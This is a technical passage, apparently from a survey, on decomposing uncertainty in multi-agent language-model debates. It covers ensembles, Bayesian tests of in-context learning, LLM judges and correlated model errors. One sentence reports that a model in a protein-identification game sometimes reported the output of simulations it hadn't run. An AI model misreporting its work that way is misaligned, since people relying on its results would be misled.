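Young's solution is to define reducibility relative to an *acquisition class*, the set of plans for gathering observations that one is allowed to use. Let $EU$ be the present epistemic term and $EU_A$ the lowest expected value to which any plan in class $A$ can bring it. Every class includes the plan of gathering nothing, so $EU_A$ is never higher than $EU$. Allowing more plans can lower $EU_A$ but can't raise it.

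Now let $S$ be the class of plans that gather more data of the usual kind, and let $R$ be a richer class that contains $S$. The total uncertainty is then

$$\underbrace{AU}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{(EU - EU_S)}_{\text{sample-reducible}} + \underbrace{(EU_S - EU_R)}_{\text{mechanism-reducible}} + \; EU_R.$$

Young divides uncertainty into sample-reducible, mechanism-reducible and aleatoric kinds. More of the same data removes sample-reducible uncertainty, but removing mechanism-reducible uncertainty requires data from a different source. The remainder, $EU_R$, is what even the richer class can't remove. In the noiseless example, the mechanism-reducible part is 1 bit and everything else is zero.

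An engineer therefore can't tell from a single figure for epistemic uncertainty whether to collect more of the same data or different data. In Young's example, an engineer who chooses wrongly could spend an unlimited budget on data from region 0 and learn nothing.

### What one observation is worth

Young also derives how much an observation $Z$ lowers the epistemic uncertainty about an answer $Y$. The information that $J$ shares with $Y$ and $Z$ together can be written in two ways, depending on which of them comes first:

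$$I(J;Y) + I(J;Z\mid Y) = I(J;Z) + I(J;Y\mid Z).$$

Rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{I(J;Y) - I(J;Y\mid Z)}_{\text{fall in the epistemic term}} = I(J;Z) - I(J;Z\mid Y).$$

The right side is the information $Z$ gives about $J$, minus the information $Z$ would still give about $J$ to someone who already knew the answer. So information about $J$ counts only if it bears on the answer. Suppose $J$ consists of the results of two separate coin flips, and the question is how the first coin landed. Looking at the second coin gives 1 bit of information about $J$, but it would give the same bit to someone who knew the answer, so its value is zero. If we chose observations by their information about $J$ alone, we would rate the two coins equally.

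The value can also be negative. Let $J$ and $Y$ be independent fair coin flips, and let $Z$ show only whether they match (their "exclusive or"). Before anyone sees $Z$, knowing $J$ wouldn't help to predict $Y$, so the 1 bit of uncertainty about $Y$ is all aleatoric. Afterwards, anyone who learned $J$ could work out $Y$, so the same bit is all epistemic, even though the odds on $Y$ are still even. $Z$ alone gives no information about $J$, but $Z$ and $Y$ together determine $J$, so the value of $Z$ is 0 − 1 = −1 bit.

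A message in a debate could work in the same way. Suppose an agent finds two answers equally likely, and a peer's message shows that the choice depends on whether 3,599 is a prime number. The agent's odds may not change, but a short calculation would now settle the question (3,599 is 59 × 61). An engineer who judged the message by the change in the epistemic term would count it as harmful, even though it showed the agent how to find the answer.

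Ordinary training data can raise the epistemic term too. In another of Young's constructions, two hypotheses about a curve agree wherever there are data but predict swings of different sizes elsewhere. At a point outside the range of the data, the epistemic term rose from 0.0115 nats with two data points to 0.0145 nats with 32 (1 bit is 0.693 nats). The extra data sharpened both hypotheses' predictions, making them easier to tell apart, but did not help show which hypothesis was right. The increase is small, but the definition requires the term to fall as data are added.

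Young uses this result to build a test. If the usual data can't distinguish the hypotheses, the epistemic term can't fall as those data accumulate, so a clear fall shows that the data can distinguish them. The test was correct in all 20 simulated runs. However, it needs the exact epistemic term, which researchers can compute only when they know all the hypotheses in advance.

### Disagreement can be far from the epistemic term

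Disagreement among a few models is only an estimate of the epistemic term. Young shows that this estimate can be much too low or much too high in ensembles, depending on how the models were trained.

To show how disagreement within an ensemble can understate epistemic uncertainty, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many simulated instances of the noisy two-region problem, each with its own $J$. The networks could not infer $J$ from the input, so they all learned to predict 50%, which gave the lowest average penalty. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 nats after 3,000 times as much training, while the true epistemic term stayed at 0.368 nats (0.53 bits).

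The networks' disagreement vanished because they had all learned the best available prediction. In an ensemble that represented the two possibilities, half the members would have predicted 0.9 and half 0.1. Training led them all to predict 0.5, where the formula counts the full bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. Young expects the same loss of disagreement in other systems trained across many tasks, including those that learn from examples in their input.

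Disagreement can be too high when the data don't determine the prediction. Young's case is a linear model with more parameters than data points. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the parameters only in directions that the training inputs cover, and in all other directions they keep their random starting values. Let $\alpha$ be the standard deviation of those starting values, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true parameters according to the prior, the beliefs held before seeing any data. For a new input $x$, with $x_\perp$ the part of it that the training inputs don't cover,

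$$\text{ensemble variance} = \alpha^2\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2, \qquad \text{correct variance} = \tau^2\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2.$$

The estimate is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Starting values with ten times the spread give 100 times the variance. Engineers normally choose $\alpha$ to make training run smoothly, and it is unrelated to how much anyone knows. In simulations with 60 parameters and 20 data points, ensembles of 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

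### A defence of ensembles

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more favourable to ensembles. They start from the bootstrap, a statistical method for estimating how much a result would change if the data had been different. Their version gives each training example a random weight, retrains the network, and repeats this many times. They use the disagreement among the resulting networks to estimate mutual information, and prove that the ratio of this estimate to the true value approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

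Their proof also gives the rate at which the epistemic term shrinks. For a yes-or-no label with true probability $p$, it is approximately

$$\frac{v}{2p(1-p)} \text{ nats},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the model's estimate of $p$. For a coin with an unknown bias, $v$ is about $p(1-p)/n$ after $n$ tosses, so the epistemic term is about $1/(2n)$ nats, or 0.0007 bits after a thousand tosses. In cases like this, more of the same data does remove epistemic uncertainty, just as Kendall and Gal's definition says.

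The members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same data, without reweighting, and differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training examples. Jain and Bates therefore split the bootstrap estimate into a part due to the data and a part due to the seed. They measured both on four classification tasks, training 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets (10 networks on each of 10 datasets for the largest task). The data part ranged from 11% of the size of the seed part, for a set of small photographs, to 66%, for a set of only 900 images of skin lesions. An ordinary ensemble's disagreement was 84% to 98% as large as the seed part and ranked the test examples in nearly the same order. Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

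This doesn't contradict Young's results, because the proof assumes that the model is correct and that the data can distinguish between different parameter values. The data can't do this in Young's two-region example. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

The experiments also don't fully match the proof. The proof covers models trained to the best fit for the data. If there is only one best fit, the seed makes no difference, and all the disagreement between models comes from the data. In the experiments, most of the disagreement came from the seed, so ensembles mainly capture a part that the proof doesn't cover. That part may still be useful for ranking examples, but its size could depend on training settings, as in Young's linear model.

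Jain and Bates suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. If so, much of what they call epistemic uncertainty is noise that averaging can remove without new information about the world. A majority vote among agents averages out noise in a similar way, even if the agents exchange no messages.

### Measuring the reduction itself

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, recommend dropping the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and defining the reduction in uncertainty directly. They start with a decision and a loss, which is a number for how bad each outcome would be. A learner's uncertainty is the loss it expects, given its beliefs, from the best decision it can make. Variance and entropy are special cases, as with the forecaster's penalties described earlier.

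Let $h_n$ be the uncertainty after $n$ observations. The expected reduction from $m$ more is

$$h_n - E_\pi[h_{n+m}],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy for gathering data and the average is over the data that this policy would really produce. If $m$ goes to infinity, the expression gives the reducible part, and whatever uncertainty is left is irreducible. The result depends on the loss, the policy and the way the learner updates its predictions. The learner doesn't have to be Bayesian. Bickford Smith and colleagues explicitly allow in-context learning, in which a language model's parameters stay fixed and only the text it reads changes, so the definition can also apply to a debate.

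From this point of view, BALD is only an estimate of the reducible part, and often a poor one. For a learner who considers every bias of a coin equally likely, BALD gives 0.28 bits for the next toss. Seeing endless tosses would remove the learner's entire 1 bit of uncertainty if the coin always lands heads, and none of it if the coin is fair. The 0.28 bits is the average reduction over all the coins the learner considers possible, so it may be far off for the actual coin. Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind when models had seen little data, even in very simple models with exact Bayesian updating.

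Yet BALD works well for choosing data. In their active-learning experiments, it led to better predictions than total entropy, even though total entropy tended to estimate the long-run reduction better. They suggest that BALD succeeds because it also estimates how much the next label will reveal about the parameters, and in their simple models it was more accurate for that. When a program requests one label at a time, the value of the next label matters more than the value of infinitely many. Most debates last only a few rounds, so their long-run limit also matters little in practice.

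Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) report in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that Sale and colleagues defended the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in 2026 and attributed its alleged failures to particular mathematical frameworks. Young's theorem is compatible with that defence because it rules out only the combination of one measure with one definition. For debate, whether to keep the two terms matters less than a limitation that both approaches share. They measure uncertainty by the learner's own beliefs, and a learner can become more certain of something false.

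Alamri and colleagues add the missing part, which they call grounding. It is the distance between the average prediction and the truth. For a question with two possible answers, the arithmetic is short. Let $m$ be the panel's average probability of the right answer. The average chance of a wrong answer is $1-m$, which equals $(1-m)^2 + m(1-m)$. The last term is the total variance, so

$$1-m = \underbrace{(1-m)^2}_{\text{grounding}} + \underbrace{\text{variance between agents}}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{\text{variance within agents}}_{\text{spread}}.$$

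The table adds grounding to the earlier example of two agents who start at 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Before the debate | Both end at 0.9 | Both end at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Disagreement | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average chance of a wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Removing the disagreement would lower the chance of error by 16 percentage points if grounding stayed at 0.25. But if the agents come to agree at 0.9 or 0.1, the panel's average moves, and grounding changes by more than the disagreement did. Grounding, like accuracy, can't be computed without the right answer.

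### A case where the split fits its use

The split is better justified when a researcher specifies the acquisition class and the new information comes from a trusted source. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) describes such a case. Companies often use a language model as a judge to grade texts in place of human experts. Experts can check only some of the grades, so someone must choose which items to send them.

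Experts may disagree about an item, and asking more of them won't change that. Lail counts this disagreement as aleatoric. The judge may also be wrong about how the experts' opinions divide, and Lail counts this ignorance as epistemic because expert labels reduce it.

Lail's method counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of expert labels. Suppose the judge predicts that the experts will split 60–30–10 between three grades, and its prediction counts as five labels. The three grades then start with 3, 1.5 and 0.5 labels. If three real experts all choose the second grade, the totals become 3, 4.5 and 0.5, and the new estimate is 38%, 56% and 6%. A regression on the labels already collected determines how many labels the prediction counts as, and this number can vary between items.

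Total entropy depends only on the estimated percentages, but the epistemic term also depends on how much evidence supports them. Suppose the estimate for each of two items is an even split between two grades. The only evidence for the first is a prediction that counts as five labels. The second has the same kind of prediction plus ten real labels, five for each grade. Both items have a total entropy of 1 bit, but the epistemic term is 0.13 bits for the first and 0.05 bits for the second. A new label is likely to be more useful for the first.

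Lail first tested the method on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. A GPT-5.6 model judged each die from a description that might say a lot about the bias or nothing. The epistemic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error and 0.08 with the true randomness of the dice, while the aleatoric estimate had correlations of −0.12 and 0.45. The judge's own statements of confidence were useless, averaging 91 out of 100 for dice whose descriptions gave no information and 15 for dice whose descriptions let the judge predict almost perfectly.

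The second test used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had marked whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Lail used each method to choose a tenth of the pairs to receive another label, then measured how much closer the estimates came to the annotators' labels that had been held back.

| How the method chose the pairs | Error removed |
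|---|---|
| Highest epistemic term | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Highest total entropy | 8.2 |

Choosing pairs by the epistemic term removed 83% more error than choosing by total entropy, which did no better than chance. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well as using the epistemic term. The regression had found the judge's predictions worth about five labels for nearly every pair, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label counts. Lail's planned main comparison used a related score, which removed 12.7 units of error, but its advantage over total entropy could have been due to chance. The results support separating ignorance from disagreement among experts, but they don't show that the judge's predictions improved the choice of pairs on real data.

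The split is suitable here because the new information is one more expert label. It comes from the group whose opinions the method is trying to estimate, so on average it moves the estimate towards the truth. A debate doesn't guarantee this, because the new information is a message from another agent, which may be wrong in the same way as the agent reading it.

### What a panel can acquire

Whether a panel's uncertainty is reducible thus depends on what the panel is allowed to acquire. There are at least six possibilities.

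| Acquisition | What it can add | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| More samples from the same agents | A better estimate of each agent's answer distribution and a steadier majority vote | Any change in those distributions |
| A message from a copy of the same model | Another attempt at the reasoning, perhaps with a step the reader missed | Facts that the model never learned |
| A message from a different model | Facts and methods from different training | Whatever both models lack |
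| A document or the output of a tool | Outside facts or a reliable calculation | What the person asking had in mind |
| A clarification from the person asking | Which question was meant | The answer to that question |
| More training | Changed parameters, which affect later questions too | Facts missing from the new training data |

The question about "kichwa" shows that the same uncertainty can be irreducible for some of the acquisition classes in the table and completely reducible for others. Suppose two copies of a model know no Swahili and give "head" and "tail" even odds. They don't disagree, so the formula counts the full bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. More samples will only confirm the even odds, and neither copy has relevant facts to offer the other. A dictionary would settle the question, and a model that had learned Swahili might too.

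In the treasure chest problem, by contrast, a copy's message was enough, because the question contained all the facts and the second agent lacked only a correct calculation. An ideal reasoner would have worked out the answer at once and gained nothing from its peer's solution. Young's definitions describe such a reasoner, because in probability theory anything that follows from known facts is itself known. Real models have to calculate the answer and can make mistakes, so Alamri and colleagues count computation, along with data and model capacity, among the resources that can change a learner's uncertainty.

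The reduction that an acquisition class makes possible can also differ from the reduction a debate achieves. Young's $EU_A$ is the result of the best plan in the class, and one plan is always to ignore all messages, so access to messages can never make it worse. A debate is a single plan, carried out by agents that may trust the wrong peer. Bickford Smith and colleagues define an expected reduction that is closer to what an engineer needs, because it depends on the policy in use and on how the learner actually updates, and it can be negative. To find out whether a debate reduces error, the engineer must also use the agents' loss against the right answers instead of their own expected loss.

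## Are sampled answers draws from a Bayesian posterior?

Computing the epistemic term exactly requires a posterior, but a debate supplies only answers. Qiao and colleagues connect the two by assuming that averaging over the agents approximates averaging over a posterior. They call this assumption "mild" and don't claim that the responses are exact draws from a posterior. The quality of the approximation depends on why the answers differ.

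### Why answers differ

Even when the model and the prompt stay the same, answers differ because the software draws tokens at random. On a Bayesian reading, each response starts from a hypothesis drawn from the posterior, and the answer follows from that hypothesis. But different posteriors can produce the same distribution of answers. Suppose a model predicts the next toss of a coin and answers "heads" half the time. Its posterior may put all its weight on a fair coin, in which case its 1 bit of uncertainty is all aleatoric. The posterior may instead be split evenly between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, which makes 0.53 of that bit epistemic. If it is split evenly between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed one, the whole bit is epistemic. Independent responses have the same distribution in all three cases, so collecting more of them doesn't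 help tell the cases apart.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, point out that a sequence of answers can separate such cases if the model sees its earlier answers before giving the next. If the coin is fair, the second predicted toss matches the first half the time. If the coin has a 90% bias towards either heads or tails, the first toss is evidence about which, and the second matches it with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the coin is two-headed or two-tailed, the tosses always match. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the covariance between successive tosses is 0, 0.16 and 0.25 in the three cases, which equals the epistemic variance. But this works only if the model treats its own earlier answers as a Bayesian would treat real tosses.

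Qiao and colleagues sampled each agent's responses separately, so their data can't be used to make this distinction. Their formula counts all the spread within an agent as aleatoric, including any part that comes from doubt between hypotheses.

An engineer can also vary the prompt, for example by telling one copy of a model to answer as an accountant and another as a physicist. Even if the engineer doesn't, copies in a debate have different prompts after the first answers, because each has read different messages. For the copies' disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty, the prompts would have to lead the model to each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. Nothing ensures this, since the engineer chooses the prompts and could raise the disagreement just by adding a copy told to disagree.

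A model's answers to different prompts may not fit a single probability distribution. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. They then checked whether the answers broke rules of probability, for example by giving "at least 95%" a higher probability than "at least 90%". When each question had its own chat, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions were in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The answers that agents give alone before a debate are like those from the separate chats.

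A panel of different models would fit the Bayesian picture if the models were random draws from a posterior based on the same data. In practice, companies choose the data, training methods and intended behaviour for their models, and an engineer then picks a few of those models for the panel. If five companies' models happen to favour a hypothesis, it gets five votes, whatever its probability. Young showed that even in ensembles that researchers train for the purpose, disagreement can vanish while the ignorance remains.

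### Disagreement from small samples

Suppose two identical agents each split evenly between two answers, and an engineer takes one response from each. Half the time the responses match, and the measured disagreement is zero. The other half of the time, each agent appears certain of a different answer, so the measured disagreement is 1 bit, the maximum for two agents. The measured disagreement therefore averages half a bit, although the true value is zero because the agents are identical.

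More responses shrink this error. If an engineer estimates a distribution over $C$ answers from $n$ responses, its entropy comes out too low by about $(C-1)/(2n)$ nats on average, because small samples tend to be more lopsided than the distribution behind them. With $N$ identical agents, the average within-agent entropy is too low by this amount. The panel's average distribution rests on $Nn$ responses, so its entropy is too low by only $(C-1)/(2Nn)$. Disagreement is the panel's entropy minus the within-agent average, and it therefore comes out too high by about

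$$\frac{C-1}{2n}-\frac{C-1}{2Nn}=\frac{(N-1)(C-1)}{2Nn}\text{ nats}.$$

For two agents, two answers and five responses per agent, as in the experiments of Qiao and colleagues, the formula gives an error of 1/20 of a nat, or 0.07 bits. The formula is a first approximation, and the exact average error is 0.09 bits when each agent is equally likely to give either answer. On an open-ended question where each agent might give any of five answers, the formula gives 0.29 bits. Adding agents increases the error slightly, to 0.12 bits for seven agents and two answers. Only more responses per agent reduce it, and two agents would need about 36 responses each to bring it down to 0.01 bits on a question with two answers.

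The size of the error also depends on how certain the agents are. The table gives exact averages for two identical agents with five responses each.

| Each agent's probability for its most common answer | True spread within an agent (bits) | Measured spread (bits) | True disagreement (bits) | Measured disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.07 |
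| 99% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |

If both agents became more certain during a debate and moved from the top row to the bottom row, the measured disagreement would fall by almost 90% even though they never disagreed. A small fall in measured disagreement between copies of one model is therefore weak evidence that they resolved anything. An engineer can check for this by randomly shuffling the responses between the agents and measuring again, because any disagreement that remains is due to chance.

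### In-context learning and the martingale test

With enough responses this error disappears, but the answers may still not come from anything like a posterior. The main argument that they do concerns in-context learning, in which a model learns from examples in its prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Italy:", a model will probably continue with "Rome". Xie and colleagues (2022) explained this ability as implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, the model infers a hidden concept from the examples (here, "capital of") and uses it to predict what comes next (summarised in Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *From Drift to Coherence*). Qiao and colleagues cite this work as a motivation for their framework. If the explanation is right, an agent in a debate has some kind of posterior, and a peer's message updates it.

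Researchers can test this without knowing the hidden concept, because a Bayesian's forecasts form a martingale. This means the present forecast equals the average of the next forecast over everything the forecaster thinks might happen.

For example, suppose a forecaster starts out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the forecaster's probability of heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, so after a single head it is 2/3. If the next toss is also heads, the forecast rises to 3/4, and if it is tails, it falls to 1/2. The forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so the average next forecast is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

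Falck and colleagues used this property to test models up to GPT-4. In one experiment, they showed a model 50 coin tosses and had it generate either 25 or 100 more, feeding each predicted toss back into the prompt. A Bayesian model would learn nothing on average from tosses it had generated. The share of heads should therefore show no trend, and the correlation between tosses shouldn't depend on how far apart they are.

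Most of the models passed with 25 extra tosses, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 extra tosses. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with written records of patients' symptoms. As the number of observed tosses grew, the epistemic uncertainty of Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian.

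Long sequences make the test hard to pass, because a model that departs from Bayesian behaviour at only 1% of steps will do so at least once in 63% of 100-step runs. Falck and colleagues therefore relied mainly on short sequences. Passing the test proves little, however, because a model that always predicts 50% passes perfectly without learning anything. A martingale can also stay near a wrong answer, which matters here because Choi and colleagues base a theorem about debate on the martingale property.

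### Newer tests

Kim and colleagues ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers visible, and recorded the model's exact probability for each option at every step. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then levelled off. Putting a few independently sampled answers into the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift.

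The results for CommonsenseQA, a set of commonsense questions, show that probabilities can be stable but poorly calibrated. Stability alone is therefore not a good reason to treat them as the model's real belief and the drift as a warm-up. The calibration error in the table measures the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| How the model answered | Accuracy | Calibration error |
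|---|---|---|
| In sequence, no earlier answers supplied | 50% | 0.13 |
| In sequence, one independent answer supplied | 74% | 0.15 |
| In sequence, five independent answers supplied | 78% | 0.20 |
| Directly, once | 78% | 0.11 |

Without the supplied answers, the model's accuracy fell by 28 percentage points when it reread its own answers. Supplying five answers restored the accuracy and made the probabilities more stable, but it made calibration worse. On a different set of questions, the supplied answers improved calibration. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee good calibration.

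Reasoning can break the martingale property too. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had six models reason step by step about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether to accept scientific papers. Another model read the reasoning and rated how strongly it favoured a "yes" at each step. They then checked whether a model's current belief predicted its next change of belief, which can't happen with a martingale. The Martingale Score is the slope of this relationship. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject, so the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. For contested opinions the slope averaged 0.10, which would widen the gap between beliefs of 0.8 and 0.3 by 0.05 in one reasoning step.

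Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain this, because if a rating is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which pushes the slope down. In forecasting, where the true outcomes were known, larger scores went with worse predictions. This suggests that the models weren't just correcting for being too cautious at first when they became more confident.

He and colleagues also had each model debate a copy of itself, with the copies assigned opposite sides. In forecasting, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none was clearly different from zero. For decisions on papers, all 18 scores were positive, 11 of them clearly so. Qiao and colleagues studied cooperative debates, which have no assigned sides. He and colleagues' results therefore show only that an exchange between copies doesn't reliably restore Bayesian behaviour.

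How far new evidence moves a Bayesian's forecast also depends on how much evidence the forecast already rests on. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give a forecast of 50%, but one more head raises the first forecast to 60% and the second only to 51%. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested whether language models' forecasts show this difference. They gave nine open models 64 coin tosses, either written out one by one or as a count of heads and tails, and then added 16 new tosses. They used the change in the forecasts to calculate how many new tosses the old evidence was equivalent to. For a Bayesian, the old evidence is equivalent to 64 new tosses in both formats. For the models, it was equivalent to 20 to 53 when the tosses were written out and 9 to 151 when they were given as a count, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the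 smallest.

Two agents with the same answer distribution may respond very differently to the same message, depending on how the evidence was laid out in their prompts. Neither part of the uncertainty formula would reveal this. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) note that models also often change their predictions when the same examples appear in a different order. They don't think this rules out a Bayesian account, because the effect of any one order can be measured against the average over all orders. But an agent in a debate reads its peers' messages in only one order.

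Written reasoning removes much of the problem when the task is a calculation. Three of the models that Li and colleagues tested wrote down the counts when allowed to reason first. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the prompt wrote out each toss or gave only the counts. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the tosses a weight near 64 in both formats, while GPT-6 Sol gave the counts only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the written-out tosses.

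Filbry and colleagues found a similar improvement in a game where a model had to identify an invented protein. There were eight possible proteins and six laboratory tests. The prompt described how each protein's hidden attributes were distributed and how the test results depended on them, so the model had to work out how probable each result was for each protein. Without reasoning, the models put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right protein than an exact Bayesian did. With reasoning, their probabilities were almost exactly right, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the Bayesian. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it hadn't run. It matched the Bayesian there too once it could run code.

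This is the best evidence that current models can update as Bayes' rule requires, but the prompt contained everything needed for the calculation. In a debate, an agent can't work out from the prompt how probable a peer's argument would be if the peer's answer were right, or if it were wrong, so it has to guess both probabilities. Long exchanges may also make updating worse. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models' updates in strategic games were approximately Bayesian at first but became less so as the interaction went on.

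### Measuring ignorance without a posterior

Some methods look for epistemic uncertainty in how a model's answers change when text is added to its prompt. In 2024 Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed one called iterative prompting, which puts earlier answers into the prompt and measures how much they change the next answer. If epistemic uncertainty is low, an earlier answer should make little difference, even when the question has several good answers. If it is high, the next answer tends to follow whatever is in the prompt.

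The coin with an unknown bias of 90% or 10% shows that such a method can put limits on the epistemic and aleatoric parts. Seeing one toss reduces a Bayesian forecaster's uncertainty about the next from 1 bit to 0.68 bits. One toss gives only partial information about the bias, so the reduction of 0.32 bits is a lower limit on the epistemic part, which is 0.53 bits. The remaining 0.68 bits is an upper limit on the aleatoric part, which is 0.47 bits.

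*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on the same inequality. It adds an auxiliary question to the prompt, chosen to give the tightest bounds, and so avoids sampling from the posterior. The bounds hold only for a Bayesian learner, which the paper describes as a key assumption, and it cites evidence that language models satisfy this assumption only approximately when they generate long texts. If a model can answer correctly but switches to a different answer because the prompt repeats it, the method would overstate the model's epistemic uncertainty. This is likely to matter in debate, where the prompt contains many answers from other agents.

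Another approach compares different models. *Uncovering Confident Failures*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, addresses the problem that a model may give the same wrong answer every time, which makes it look certain. The method samples a few responses from each of several models of similar size and measures how similar in meaning the responses are within each model and between models. The difference between these two similarities is the epistemic term, which the paper adds to the usual measure of spread within one model. The combined score was better than the spread alone at predicting which answers were right and at deciding when a model should decline to answer. The epistemic term helped most on tasks with nearly unique correct answers, where it revealed confident errors that the spread had missed.

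This is good evidence that disagreement between models is informative, even if none of the models is Bayesian. But the method can expose a confident error only if the other models don't make the same one.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

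| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Random picking is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even unrelated students. For a panel, though, the lack of disagreement matters more than the reason for a shared error. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel may therefore make their disagreement a poorer guide to what they don't know.

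Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors do to a panel. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, the set with three possible labels that Lail also used. The right answer was whichever label most of the 100 human annotators had chosen. Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and computed the average correlation $\bar\phi$ between two judges' errors. For $k$ judges, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

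$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

With $k=9$ and $\bar\phi=0.391$, the panel is equivalent to 9/4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. A majority of judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right about 94% of the time.

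The usual ways of adding variety made little difference. Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels or raising the temperature left the panel worth 2.15 to 2.17 votes, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 1.94. Errors were nearly as correlated between families as within them, and a panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes.

People share errors too, because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison with models favours the people, since their own majority set the answer key, and a judge's "error" on an ambiguous item may be a reasonable minority view. But ambiguity can't fully explain the models' shared errors, because the nine models were worth 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies and the right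 choice is fixed in advance.

Kohli's counts also show how well disagreement among the judges works as a warning. One vote from each judge is enough to separate unanimous items from the rest, so their full answer distributions aren't needed.

| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agreed | 290 | 29 |
| At least one judge disagreed | 430 | 251 |

The judges disagreed on 251 of the panel's 280 errors, so disagreement is a useful signal, but they also disagreed on 430 of the 720 items that the majority got right. The other 29 errors were unanimous. They make up 9.1% of the unanimous items, compared with about 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. An engineer who sent only disputed items to a debate would skip all 29. On another 22 items, every judge was wrong but they split between the two wrong labels. The engineer would send these items to a debate,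 but no judge would start it with the right answer.

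## What did the split show when it was computed during debates?

Qiao and colleagues measured both parts of the uncertainty in every round of their debates and compared them with accuracy. Disagreement between the agents fell in both helpful and harmful debates, but the spread of each agent's own answers stayed low or fell in the helpful ones and stayed high or rose in the harmful ones. They then trained a pair of models with rewards inspired by these findings. The weaker model averaged 66.5% after five rounds, compared with 54.8% without training.

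### A hidden belief behind each answer

The framework assumes that an agent's answer follows from a hidden belief, written $\varphi$. This belief covers the theorems the agent considers relevant, its plan for the solution and the answers it has in mind. If $x$ is the question and $c$ is the set of messages the agent has read, the probability of answer $y$ is an average over the beliefs the agent might hold:

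$$p(y\mid x,c)=\int p(y\mid\varphi)\,p(\varphi\mid x,c)\,d\varphi.$$

The model's parameters stay fixed during a debate, so a message can only change the weights $p(\varphi\mid x,c)$. For example, a peer's solution that uses similar triangles may make the agent more likely to try them too.

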